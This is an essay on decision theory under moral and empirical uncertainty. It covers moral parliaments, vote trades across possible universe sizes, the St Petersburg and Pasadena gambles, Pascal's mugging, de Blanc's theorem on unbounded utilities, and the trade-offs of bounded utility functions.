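Alice and Bob also made a bet they both welcomed, but because they disagreed about the colour of the cake. Tom and Eve agree about the probabilities but disagree about how much is at stake in each universe. Either kind of disagreement gives two people different incentives, so they can make a trade that both welcome.

People can make deals like this one in practice. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes several in its discussion of agreements about what happens after AI matches or exceeds human abilities. A less risk-averse person could insure a more risk-averse one against uncertainty about how rich society will become. Some philanthropists already hold shares in companies that will do well if the philanthropists' cause becomes more urgent, so that they have more money when it would do the most good.

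### A deal inside one person

Many people find both Tom's and Eve's views partly convincing. They could use a moral parliament, the method that Tomasik preferred to 0–1 scales. Bostrom described it in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009), calling it a kind of metaphor and admitting that it was "a bit under-determined". *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a fuller version. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

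Delegates can trade votes on one issue for votes on another, which gives a theory more influence over the decisions that are most important according to that theory. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She has 40% confidence in a theory on which only human welfare matters, and this theory slightly favours the pork pie. The other theories in her parliament all forbid the pie, and some of them treat eating it as a serious matter. Without a trade, the pie has a 40% chance of winning. But the delegates who favour it have little at stake, so they might vote for something else in return for support on an issue they care about more.

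Dai pointed out that delegates could also trade votes in one universe for votes in another. Suppose someone has equal confidence in Tom's view and Eve's, so each view gets 50 of the 100 delegates. The two sides agree that Tom's will have 70 votes if the universe is large and only 5 if it is small. Eve's side then expects 62.5 votes on average instead of 50. If Tom's side values a vote in the large universe 10 times as much as one in the small universe, the value of its expected votes rises from 275 to 352.5.

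Physicists now estimate that the universe can support only about 10^120 operations. If the delegates had made this deal when the question was open, Eve's side would now have 95 of the 100 votes, and this person should care very little about whether humanity ever uses the resources of other galaxies. Dai noticed that he still seemed to care. Updateless decision theory suggests that he should act as if the deal had been made, because under that theory agents follow the policy that would have looked best before they had any evidence. But when Dai returned to the idea in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), he conceded that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument.

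The subject came up again in the comments on *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* (Davidmanheim, 2021), which argues for giving the near and far future roughly equal weight. Dai wrote there that making the deal and refusing it both seem wrong. If the two sides make the deal, one of them ends up with almost all the votes once the size of the universe is known. If they refuse, they are like a group of people who pass up gains from trade.

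### Whether to honour a deal that nobody made

William Kiely replied that ordinary reasoning already supports the same conclusion, without invoking a past deal. A philanthropist who is unsure about the size of the universe might split their money evenly between short-term and long-term causes. If the universe turns out to be large, long-term causes look more valuable and should get more of the money. If it turns out to be small, they should get less.

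Kiely is right about the direction of the shift, but its size can be very different. The small universe is only small compared with 3^^^3. At Bostrom's estimate of 10^17 operations per second for a human brain, 10^120 operations could run more than 10^93 lives of a hundred years each. If the philanthropist compares Tom's view and Eve's by counting lives, Tom's still wins easily, even though the deal would leave his side with 5% of the votes. But if the philanthropist puts each view on a 0–1 scale that covers both universes, the large universe takes up so much of Tom's scale that nothing in the small one counts for more than a tiny fraction of it. Eve's side would then win even more decisively than under the deal. So how much the philanthropist should shift depends on how the two scales are compared, which can't be settled by learning the size of the universe.

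Kiely also doubted that both sides could keep the deal. If the universe had turned out to be large, the self-interested side would have had to give up a lot. People who make huge sacrifices tend to become less productive, sometimes for years, so the long-term side might have gained nothing. It would then have no reason to keep its part of the deal in the small universe. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the bargain would be fine for some species close to humans, but he didn't expect the parts of a human being to abide by it.

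This objection is weaker than it looks when the ratio between the universes, R, is very large. In the parliament, Tom's side gives up 45 votes in the small universe for 20 in the large one, which is worthwhile if R is more than 2.25. If Eve's side could hand over only a hundredth of what it promised, R would have to be more than 225, still far smaller than the ratio in Dai's example. Kiely's objection rules out the deal only if extra sacrifice does no good at all, or does harm. He does say that trying to put much more effort into long-term goals would be counterproductive, which is plausible for someone who already works hard on them but less so for someone who has barely started.

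The parliament's own rules may provide a simpler solution. In Newberry and Ord's version, the parliament forms when a person faces a decision, and it takes the person's beliefs at that time as given. A parliament that meets today therefore starts from the belief that the universe is small, so Tom's delegates gain nothing by giving up votes. No earlier session took place, so they have no previous deal to honor.

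But a parliament that never trades in advance can leave every theory worse off. In the example, both sides expected to do better with the deal than without it. Dai suggested that if a person's sides don't trade with each other, somebody else might even exploit that person by making a separate deal with each side.

| Deal | If the universe is small | If the universe is large |
|---|---|---|
| A broker's deal with Tom's side | −$1,000,000 | +$90,000 |
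| A broker's deal with Eve's side | +$500,000 | −$100,000 |
| Total for the person | −$500,000 | −$10,000 |

Tom's side accepts because R is so large, and Eve's side accepts because it expects to gain $200,000. The person loses money in both universes, and the broker keeps the difference. If the two sides could trade directly, they could split that money and the broker would have nothing to offer. A person who added the two sides' values together on a fixed scale before deciding would also avoid the loss, because they would see that the two deals together only lose money.

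This is a good reason to let the sides trade while a question is still open, but a much weaker reason to honour a trade that never took place. Anyone reconstructing the trade later has to guess its terms. Tom's side could have given anything from just over 1 vote to just under R votes in the small universe for each vote in the large one. When R is astronomical, that range runs from giving up almost nothing to giving up every vote his side had. The person would also have to decide which past state of ignorance to bargain from, since the odds they gave to a large universe would have changed as they learned more. A deal made in advance avoids both problems. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes deals in which people concentrate their influence in the worlds where they think the moral stakes are highest, on terms both parties accept before either knows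 which world is real.

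## Prospects with no finite expected utility

Tom had only two sizes of universe to consider, so his expected utility was finite, however absurdly large. An agent that gives some probability to infinitely many sizes may have no expected utility to maximise. The best-known case is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2 units of utility if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected utility is

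1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that no price is right for a ticket to this game. A version that pays nothing if the first n tosses are all tails is worth n units. The full game sometimes pays more than this version and never pays less, so it is worth more than n, whatever n is. But an infinite price would be too high, because every possible win is finite, so anyone who swapped something worth more than every finite amount for a ticket would be sure to lose. Inventing new kinds of infinite number doesn't help, since each is also either too low or too high.

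### Size against improbability

The prizes in the coin game double because somebody wrote the rules that way. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent could get into the same trouble just by assigning probabilities in a standard way. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. (This number has one more arrow than 3^^^3, and is far larger.)

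The story is very improbable, but it may not be improbable enough to offset the size of the threat. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, halves a world's starting probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that produces it. Twenty extra bits make a world about a million times less probable. But a short program can compute 3^^^^3, so making the threat that large adds very few bits. Even if the rest of the story takes millions of bits to describe, its probability is still far larger than 1 in 3^^^^3, and the threat outweighs everything else the agent cares about.

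Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) works through smaller numbers. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol lives, or 10^100. A sceptic can reply that the full story takes more than 332 bits to write down, so its probability is below about 10^−100 and the offer is worth less than one life. If the stranger offers to save a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol, the same reply works only if the story takes more than a googol bits to write down, which it doesn't.

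The same problem arises without the stranger. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* describes a series of worlds, one for each whole number m. In world m, a program reproduces everything the agent has observed so far and then runs a long happy life m^^^m times. Writing down m takes about log₂ m bits, so the probability of world m shrinks only in proportion to 1/m. Dividing m^^^m by m makes hardly any difference, so the expected number of happy lives is infinite.

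An agent can't always get around this by adding up worlds from the most probable to the least and stopping when the total settles, because it may never settle. For example, it never settles if the worlds have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and option A is better than option B by 1 unit in the first world, worse by 3 in the second, better by 9 in the third, and so on.

| Worlds added | Probability of the latest | A's advantage there | Running total | Better option so far |
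|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| 2 | 1/4 | −3 | −0.25 | B |
| 3 | 1/8 | 9 | 0.88 | A |
| 4 | 1/16 | −27 | −0.81 | B |
| 5 | 1/32 | 81 | 1.72 | A |

Every new world reverses the choice, and each swing in the running total is larger than the last. The agent's choice therefore depends on where it stops adding worlds.

### De Blanc's theorem

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc proved that a large class of agents have this problem. Each such agent feeds numbers into an unknown function and gets utility from the outputs. It gives some probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen, and each of these probabilities has a computable lower limit. If the agent's utility function is computable, the expected utility of trying a new input converges if and only if the utility function is bounded.

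Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and compare whole policies. The theorem assumes that:

- The agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and a program can calculate a lower limit on that probability from a description of the environment.
- The agent's utility depends only on the sequence of its perceptions.
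- Utility is computably unbounded from above, which means that for any number, a program can find a finite string of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility.

Given these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The proof defines B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs, in a fixed list of all computer programs, prints before stopping. No computable function stays above B forever. For each n, de Blanc constructs an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then, whatever the agent does, gives it perceptions with a utility of at least B(n). The lower bounds on the probabilities are computable, so one divided by the probability of such an environment can't stay above B(n) forever. The utility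 multiplied by the probability is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many n, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge to a finite number.

Gathering evidence doesn't help. These environments predict everything the agent has seen, so conditioning never lowers their probability.

De Blanc calls the assumption about perceptions perhaps the most questionable, since it is like caring about how you perceive your family instead of about your family. But dropping it may not help much, because the argument about happy lives doesn't require the agent to perceive them. An uncomputable utility function could also avoid the problem. For example, if utility is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's perceptions, it is unbounded, but every policy has a finite expected utility. The agent could also rule out some computable environments, or have bounded utilities.

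Even an agent that can evaluate its policies may have no best one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using Solomonoff's rule, with a wide range of utility functions. In one example, the agent ought to take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. To avoid cases like this, the paper requires utility to be continuous, which means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. If the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, every continuous utility function is also bounded, so requiring continuity removes de Blanc's problem too.

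### Changing the stakes without an expected utility

The two-line proof of invariance depends on comparing expected utilities. If both are infinite, neither is larger, and if they are undefined, they can't be compared.

Expected utility also fails to distinguish some gambles when one is clearly better. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd gamble always yields 1 unit more than the St Petersburg gamble, but both have infinite expected utility. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) points out that treating all gambles with infinite expected utility as equally good violates the independence axiom. It adds that maximizing expected utility offers no guidance when a gamble combines infinite expected gains with infinite expected losses, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

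Relabelling utilities still doesn't change how the agent ranks its prospects. But suppose we double the stakes by replacing every outcome with one that has twice its utility. Should the agent still rank its prospects in the same order? Goodsell answers this from fairly standard axioms. The ranking of prospects is complete and transitive and satisfies independence. It orders prospects with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, and every real number is the utility of some outcome. The ranking also respects stochastic dominance, which means that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding each level of utility, and a higher chance for some level.

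Invariance is consistent with these axioms, though it doesn't follow from them. The axioms are also consistent with a companion principle, that swapping gains and losses reverses the ranking. To prove consistency, Goodsell begins with a ranking that leaves some prospects incomparable and shows that one can always add more comparisons without breaking either principle. Zorn's lemma, a theorem of set theory, then guarantees that a complete ranking exists. The proof doesn't show how to construct one, so an agent couldn't use it to settle every choice.

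Still, the two principles settle some cases exactly. One is the alternating St Petersburg prospect, P, which pays −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility would be −1 + 1 − 1 + …, which doesn't converge. But if the first coin toss isn't heads, the player faces the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2. So P is a 1/2 chance of −2 and a 1/2 chance of P multiplied by −2.

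Suppose P is better than a certain −1/2. Multiplying by −2 reverses the comparison, so P multiplied by −2 is worse than a certain 1. By independence, P is then worse than an even chance of −2 and 1, which is worth −1/2. So P is worse than −1/2, a contradiction. Supposing instead that P is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction by the same steps. Since the ranking is complete, P must be worth exactly −1/2.

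The St Petersburg game gives a 1/2 chance of 2 and a 1/2 chance of the same game with every prize doubled. If doubling the prizes doubled the game's value v, then v would equal (1/2)(2) + (1/2)(2v) = 1 + v, which is impossible for any number. We can make the same point without assigning the game a number. If the doubled game were twice as good as the original, a 1/2 chance of the doubled game and a 1/2 chance of 0 would be as good as the original. But the original is better, because it gives the same chance of the doubled game with 2 in place of 0. So doubling every prize improves the game but doesn't make it twice as good. This is consistent with invariance, which requires only that if St Petersburg is better than some other prospect, doubled St Petersburg is also better than that prospect doubled.

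The Pasadena prospect, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, pays 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on, with the same probabilities as before. The terms of its expected utility are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. In that order they add up to the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. But if we repeatedly take one positive term and then two negative ones, they add up to half as much. The coin game gives no obvious reason to prefer either order.

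Goodsell shows that the Pasadena prospect is worth exactly ln 2, given one more axiom, a continuity condition. Under this condition, if every prospect in a sequence is at least as good as some fixed prospect, then so is the sequence's limit, where closeness to the limit is measured by the expected difference in utility. The proof compares the Pasadena prospect with a worse one called Highland Park.

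| First heads on toss | Probability | Pasadena | Highland Park | Difference × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −16/3 | 1/12 |

In Highland Park, each gain comes with a loss that is twice as large and half as probable. The gains alone have infinite expected utility, as in St Petersburg, but here Goodsell can prove that doubling the gains doubles their value. The gains and losses therefore balance, and Highland Park is worth 0. The differences in the last column are all positive and add up to ln 2 in any order, so the Pasadena prospect is worth ln 2.

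These results depend on completeness. The argument about P shows that it is neither better nor worse than −1/2, but an agent that finds some prospects incomparable need not conclude that the two are equally good. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a more cautious theory, which rules out an option only if another one stochastically dominates it. On this theory, an agent offered a certain 100 units or the Pasadena prospect may choose either. Goodsell's axioms require it to take the 100, which seems the better choice.

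### Worlds with duplicates

None of this solves Pascal's mugging. *New Pascal's Mugging idea for potential solution* suggests that the stakes of ordinary decisions may grow as fast as the mugger's threat, because every world has a slightly more complex counterpart that contains two identical copies of it, and another that contains four. In general, X extra bits, plus a small constant for the instruction to copy, are enough to specify R copies, where R is the largest number that X bits can describe.

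Suppose the mugger's story is a billion times (about 30 bits) less probable than the ordinary explanation that the mugger is lying. Then the story is about as probable as the mugger lying in a universe with R copies of the whole scene, where R is the largest number that 30 bits can describe. If R is sufficiently larger than 3^^^^3, the five dollars that R people would each lose matter more than the mugger's threat.

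Commenters objected that 30 bits in ordinary binary notation can only specify numbers up to about a billion, and that explaining a more powerful notation takes bits too. The proposal's author accepted that the proposal might work only when the difference in complexity is larger. The mugger's world also has counterparts with duplicates, but describing the mugger takes some of the bits, so at any given complexity fewer are left to specify copies. The idea also assumes that the copies choose together and that the agent values each one in full.

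Every option has infinite expected utility for an agent that counts duplicates, so the agent needs another way to compare them. In a toy model, each hypothesis is half as probable as the one before, while the utility of A grows tenfold and that of B fivefold from one hypothesis to the next.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Utility of A | Utility of B | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
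| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 200 | 25 | 25 | 3.125 |

Both totals are infinite, but A is better on every hypothesis, so A seems clearly the right choice.

A commenter replied that this kind of comparison depends on how the contributions are arranged. Suppose option C contributes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in successive worlds, and option D contributes 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. D is ahead in every world. Moving each of D's contributions two worlds along gives 0, 0, 2, 3 and so on. C is then ahead in every world, though D's total still includes exactly the same numbers. With finite totals, moving contributions between worlds would make no difference.

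The author answers that an option is better if it is better in every world, even if rearranging the contributions would suggest otherwise. That seems reasonable, since moving a contribution changes what the agent would get in each world. But this answer works only if real choices resemble the toy model, and the author's argument that they do is weaker than it first appeared. The author now claims only that one option stays ahead whenever the agent adds up some number of the simplest worlds. Another commenter asked how much the agent should pay to get A instead of B. A's lead grows without limit, so the agent should apparently pay any finite price. The author agreed that this is wrong and that the proposal doesn't fix it.

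### Dividing by the number of people affected

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the agent's probabilities instead. If 3^^^3 people exist, only a handful of them can decide the fate of all the others, so a randomly chosen person is very unlikely to be one of them. Before seeing any evidence, the agent should therefore assign a probability of roughly 1/N to being able to decide the fate of N people. When it multiplies N lives by 1/N, N cancels, and a bigger threat is no more persuasive than a smaller one. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this adjustment a leverage penalty.

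Yudkowsky worries that no evidence could overcome such a penalty. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googolplex lives and, when you object, tears open the sky to show you the machine that will do it. You would need about a googol bits of evidence to make the offer probable, far more than a human brain can take in, so you would have to go on believing that the stranger was lying. Similarly, if a colleague found simple equations that explained dark energy perfectly but also implied that our descendants could create a googolplex people, you would have to reject them.

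An agent that multiplied the utilities by 1/N instead of the probability would make the same choices, but it could still believe the equations.

The penalty is less drastic for a universe like the one we observe. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that about a hundred billion humans have ever lived. The penalty makes our chance of being among those early humans about 10^−68. Overcoming that improbability takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room provides far more. So we can still believe that we could affect the whole future of the galaxies.

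Yudkowsky also found a partial answer to the worry about the open sky. Suppose the sky is a billion times more likely to open if the stranger is telling the truth. The probability that the offer is real then rises from 1/N to a billion/N, so the offer is now worth a billion lives, and you should pay. The same evidence would lead you to pay the same amount if the stranger had claimed a much larger number. Your behaviour therefore responds to evidence, although you still think the stranger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky found this suspicious and would rather conclude, after seeing the sky open, that the original probability had been a mistake.

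A leverage penalty isn't enough without a penalty for complexity. If the leverage penalty alone makes the chance of saving N people exactly 1/N, then five dollars buys one life on average. But you could instead ask the stranger to save N/500 people for a penny, which has probability 500/N, so the penny also buys one life on average. The expected total is also still infinite, because the possibilities of saving N people, N + 1 people, N + 2 people and so on each add one life. If the agent also makes more complex worlds less probable, those contributions shrink and the total should converge.

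Hanson's reasoning is about decision-makers. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* notes that a world might contain vast numbers of beings whose lives matter but who never decide anything. A decision-maker in such a world could affect all of them without being unusual among decision-makers. Yudkowsky's version can avoid this problem by counting every part of the world's chain of causes and effects, not only the agents. But it is harder to say why an agent should regard itself as a random part of that chain, since most of the parts don't think.

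### What unbounded utilities rule out

Even an agent with a perfect way to assign probabilities might have to consider a prospect like the St Petersburg game. Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) shows that unbounded preferences then conflict with principles that seem harmless. One of these is dominance, the principle that if we replace every part of a mixture of prospects with something better, the whole mixture should get better.

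Suppose a prospect gives a 1/2 chance of utility 0, a 1/4 chance of 1, a 1/8 chance of 3, a 1/16 chance of 9, and so on. We can improve every outcome by replacing 0 with an even chance of 0 or 1, 1 with an even chance of 0 or 3 (which is worth 1.5), 3 with an even chance of 0 or 9, and so on. The chance of 0 is then 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is still 1/2, and the chances of the other utilities are also unchanged. Dominance therefore implies that the prospect is better than itself.

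If utilities are unbounded in both directions, an even weaker principle fails. It says that a mixture of prospects that are all worse than some outcome can't be better than that outcome. Consider a single prospect whose payoffs are A's advantages in the earlier worlds, 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on. If we pair the 1 with the −3, the 9 with the −27, and so on, each pair has an average below 0. But if we leave the 1 by itself and pair the −3 with the 9, the −27 with the 81, and so on, each part has an average above 0. So the same prospect should be both worse and better than 0.

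Christiano's theorem shows a drawback of Goodsell's axioms, though it doesn't refute them, since they are consistent. This prospect gives a one-half chance of 1 and a one-half chance of the prospect itself multiplied by −3, so the argument that gave P a value of −1/2 gives this one a value of 0.2. On Goodsell's theory, it is therefore better than 0, even though we can divide it completely into parts that are each worse than 0. On that theory, this never happens with finitely many parts, so anyone who accepts it has to say that infinite mixtures differ from finite ones.

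*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) reaches a similar result without assuming expected utility theory. In its example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for a hundred years at 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them your chance of living at all is less than one in 10^21. You can refuse some trade, no matter how much longer a life it offers for a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. You can prefer the final ticket to the original, which they call recklessness. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which means giving up transitivity.

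Bounded utilities lead to timidity and unbounded utilities lead to recklessness. A reckless agent will always trade its current prize for a one-half chance of some large enough prize, trade that for a quarter chance of some larger prize, and so on. We can combine these prizes into a gamble, like the St Petersburg gamble, that is better than each of its outcomes. If we also accept the plausible principle that one option is at least as good as another when it turns out at least as well whatever happens, a reckless agent would also give up any finite reward for the slightest chance of an infinite one.

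Russell and Isaacs describe how a gamble that is better than each of its outcomes could cost someone money. Lin values each dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate, identical game and to add $100, but Lin has to make a trip that costs $50. She makes the trip and learns on arrival that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own game hasn't been played yet, so her ticket is worth more to her than any sum of money, including the $116 she would get from the swap. She keeps her ticket and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won.

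If Lin thinks ahead, she can avoid this trip, but she can still lose money in another way. Suppose the stranger plans to meet her, tell her what her ticket has won, and then offer his unplayed ticket in exchange for hers plus $100. She knows that she will accept, however much hers has won. For now, she would rather keep her ticket and lose $50 than have his and lose $100, so she pays $50 to cancel the meeting. She could have kept her ticket for free by meeting him and refusing. The agent halfway through an update made the same mistake when it paid to cancel a free offer.

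Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if you would prefer one option whatever the answer to a question, you should prefer it before you know the answer, even if there are infinitely many possible answers. Savage had assumed this for questions with finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting his version, such as avoiding sure losses and not paying to remain ignorant, don't depend on the number of answers. That is a good argument against anyone who defends expected utility on those grounds. A defender of unbounded utility can reply that the principle fails for gambles worth more than all their outcomes, but Lin still loses $50 and gets nothing in return.

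### Keeping the troublesome prospects out

The other way to defend unbounded utility is to limit which prospects the theory covers. In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) showed that theories like Savage's can allow unbounded utility if they include a condition he called truncation-continuity. They then cover normal distributions, for example, which have a finite average but no highest or lowest value.

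*Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms with a similar aim. The revised axioms allow St Petersburg, with infinite value, and exclude the alternating version from the start. The argument is an analogy with areas under curves. The sine function has no definite total area over the whole number line. We accept this without concluding that numbers must have an upper limit, and we could equally accept that some prospects have no utility.

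A commenter objected that people do give such prospects some probability. The commenter asked whether you would be absolutely certain that an offer was false if somebody who claimed to be God offered you an alternating St Petersburg game for $1,000. The commenter suggested that a theory that ignores this question is like a voting system that avoids an impossibility theorem by ignoring the elections that cause trouble. The author replied that every theory has to exclude something, and that preferences about everything won't satisfy reasonable axioms.

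This defence is reasonable for an agent whose probabilities shrink fast enough as outcomes become extremely good or extremely bad. Such an agent can have unbounded utilities and face infinitely many possible outcomes. But de Blanc's theorem shows that an agent can't get such probabilities just by favouring simple worlds. In the discussion of his post, Christiano said that his own beliefs about how many happy people there might be seem to have no finite average, so he can't avoid the problem by declining exotic bets. The agent therefore needs something like a leverage penalty, and it needs to believe that penalty, because otherwise it is only ignoring the worlds that stop its expected utility from being finite.

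Infinite value is also compatible with the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She prefers any increase in her chance of the aquarium, however small, to any increase in her chance of the park, and considers her chance of the park only to break ties. For her, the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, so no ordinary utility function can represent her preferences. But she can't construct a St Petersburg gamble out of three outcomes, and she never violates the principle. It forbids only an endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before.

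## Utilities with a ceiling in large worlds

An agent can also keep its expected utilities finite by having bounded utilities. If every utility lies between 0 and 1, so does every average of them, and no world can be valuable enough to make up for a tiny probability. Suppose the agent cares about the number n of good lives, and its utility function is

u(n) = 1 − exp(−n/c).

c sets how quickly utility approaches the ceiling of 1. When n is much smaller than c, utility is nearly proportional to the number of lives. At 10c lives, utility is within 0.005% of the ceiling. Here is how two such agents choose between 10^10 lives for certain and an even chance of 3×10^10 lives or none.

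| c | 10^10 for certain | Even chance of 3×10^10 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.632 | 0.475 | The certain lives |
| 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^−10 | 1.5 × 10^−10 | The gamble |

The choice switches when c is about 2.08×10^10.

A chance p of any number of lives has an expected utility of at most p. For small p, a utility of p is about as good as pc lives for certain. So an agent with c = 10^10 values a one-in-a-trillion chance of any number of lives at no more than about a hundredth of a life, but an agent with c = 10^20 can value it at up to about 100 million lives. Pascal's mugger could still get a great deal out of the second agent, even though its utilities are bounded.

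### A case for a ceiling, and its price

Alex Mennen uses a choice with ordinary probabilities to argue that utility isn't proportional to the number of lives. Humanity can grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives, or it can take a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of going extinct now. If utility is proportional to lives, the gamble is ten times as good. Mennen thinks almost everyone would refuse it. A leverage penalty doesn't help, because nothing in the example is very improbable.

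One commenter replied that people don't feel how much larger 10^102 is because the exponents 100 and 102 look similar. Mennen accepted that ignoring scale is often a bias, but found this preference too strong to dismiss as one. Another commenter suggested that people find having no civilisation at all especially bad. A fixed bonus for having one, with utility otherwise proportional to lives, would explain the preference only if the bonus were worth more than 10^100 lives, and the gamble would win again if the numbers were 10^200 and 10^202. With a ceiling and c = 10^100, the certain civilisation has an expected utility of 0.632 against 0.1 for the gamble, and it stays ahead at every larger size. The same agent would still prefer a 10% chance of saving 100 lives to saving one for certain.

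The drawback of a ceiling is that beyond some number, more lives hardly count. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An upgraded machine saves 10,000, but has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. The next upgrade saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails, and so on. Each upgrade looks excellent, since it saves ten times as many people and loses one life in one case out of a thousand.

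With c = 10^10, the agent accepts each upgrade until the machine saves 10^12 lives, then refuses the upgrade to 10^13. The extra nine trillion lives would add less than 10^−43 to its utility, while a single life in the failed case adds 10^−10. Anyone who thinks each life matters as much as the last will find this refusal hard to accept.

### Learning that larger worlds are possible

Suppose the agent chose c = 10^10 when it thought the world had room for a few tens of billions of lives. It then learns that there is room for 10^20. It might want to stretch its utility function by raising c to 10^20, so that utility again levels off roughly where the world runs out of room.

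This looks like renormalisation, but it isn't a rescaling. Stretching divides the utility of 10^10 lives by about 6.3 billion and the utility of 3×10^10 lives by about 3.2 billion. Before the change, the agent thought 10^10 lives for certain as good as a 67% chance of 3×10^10. Afterwards, it thinks them only as good as a 33% chance. (When the holiday agent halved its utilities to fit Dubrovnik in, Bangkok still matched a 75% chance of Cardiff.)

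So stretching the function changes the agent's preferences, and the news of a larger world doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to do that. The original function already assigns 10^20 lives a utility just below 1. By that function, stretching is harmful, because the agent will later take gambles that it now thinks are bad. Stretching also weakens the protection that the ceiling was meant to provide. If the agent stretches its function whenever it hears of a larger world, a mugger can trigger the change by telling it about one.

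An agent that wants to keep its old preferences and also care about larger worlds can halve its old utilities and use the other half of the scale for the new possibilities:

u(n) = ½(1 − exp(−n/10^10)) + ½(1 − exp(−n/10^20)).

For small numbers of lives the second term is negligible, so the change in effect halves their utility, and the certain 10^10 lives still beat the gamble by 0.316 to 0.238. But 10^20 lives now have utility 0.816, compared with 0.5 for 10^12. The agent has still decided to care about something it was almost indifferent to before, though this leaves its old choices nearly unchanged.

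Paul Christiano, who proved the impossibility results for unbounded utilities, has said that if two equally simple universes had sizes 10^20 and 10^30, he might care twice as much about what happens in the larger one, but more likely only 1.000001 times as much, or no more at all. Within a single universe, he thinks twice as much flourishing is much closer to twice as good.

In a simple version of this view, utility is the share of a universe's potential that its inhabitants achieve. An agent with this utility function should change its utilities when it learns that its universe is larger. If it is sure of the new size, the change is a global rescaling. But if it thinks either size is possible, a life in the larger universe counts for only a ten-billionth as much as a life in the smaller one. Christiano accepts that he cares less about each life in a big universe. A participant in the same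 discussion found this counterintuitive, which seems fair, since the people whose lives count for less are no different from the others.

### Lives that exist whatever the agent does

So far, the agent has chosen how many lives there are in total. Usually many people exist, or have existed, whatever it does. If there are m of these background lives, the utility of adding n more is

u(m + n) − u(m) = exp(−m/c) × (1 − exp(−n/c)).

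The last bracket is the utility that n lives would have if nobody else existed. The background multiplies it by exp(−m/c), which is the same for every option and so cancels. With c = 10^10 and m = 10^12, every difference in utility shrinks by a factor of about 10^43, and the agent still makes the same choices.

The questioner in *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain*, a forum discussion, hoped for something like this. In the questioner's example, an immortal altruist who did an enormous amount of good in ancient Egypt now has to decide how to help people today. It would be odd if past success made the altruist choose differently. The questioner suggested that the value of doing good and the value of the resources it uses up might shrink in the same proportion, which is what happens with the exponential function.

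Most functions with a ceiling don't have this property. Take u(n) = n/(n + c), with c = 10^10 again.

| Background lives | Gain from 10^10 for certain | Expected gain from the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | The certain lives |
| 10^12 | 0.000097 | 0.000143 | The gamble |

The choice switches once there are more than 2×10^10 background lives, because each gain is then small compared with what already exists, and the curve is nearly straight over such a small range.

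Denti's proof shows that for background lives never to affect a choice, adding them must always amount to a positive affine transformation of the utilities. Among increasing functions, only straight lines and exponentials meet this condition, and of these only exponentials can level off at a ceiling.

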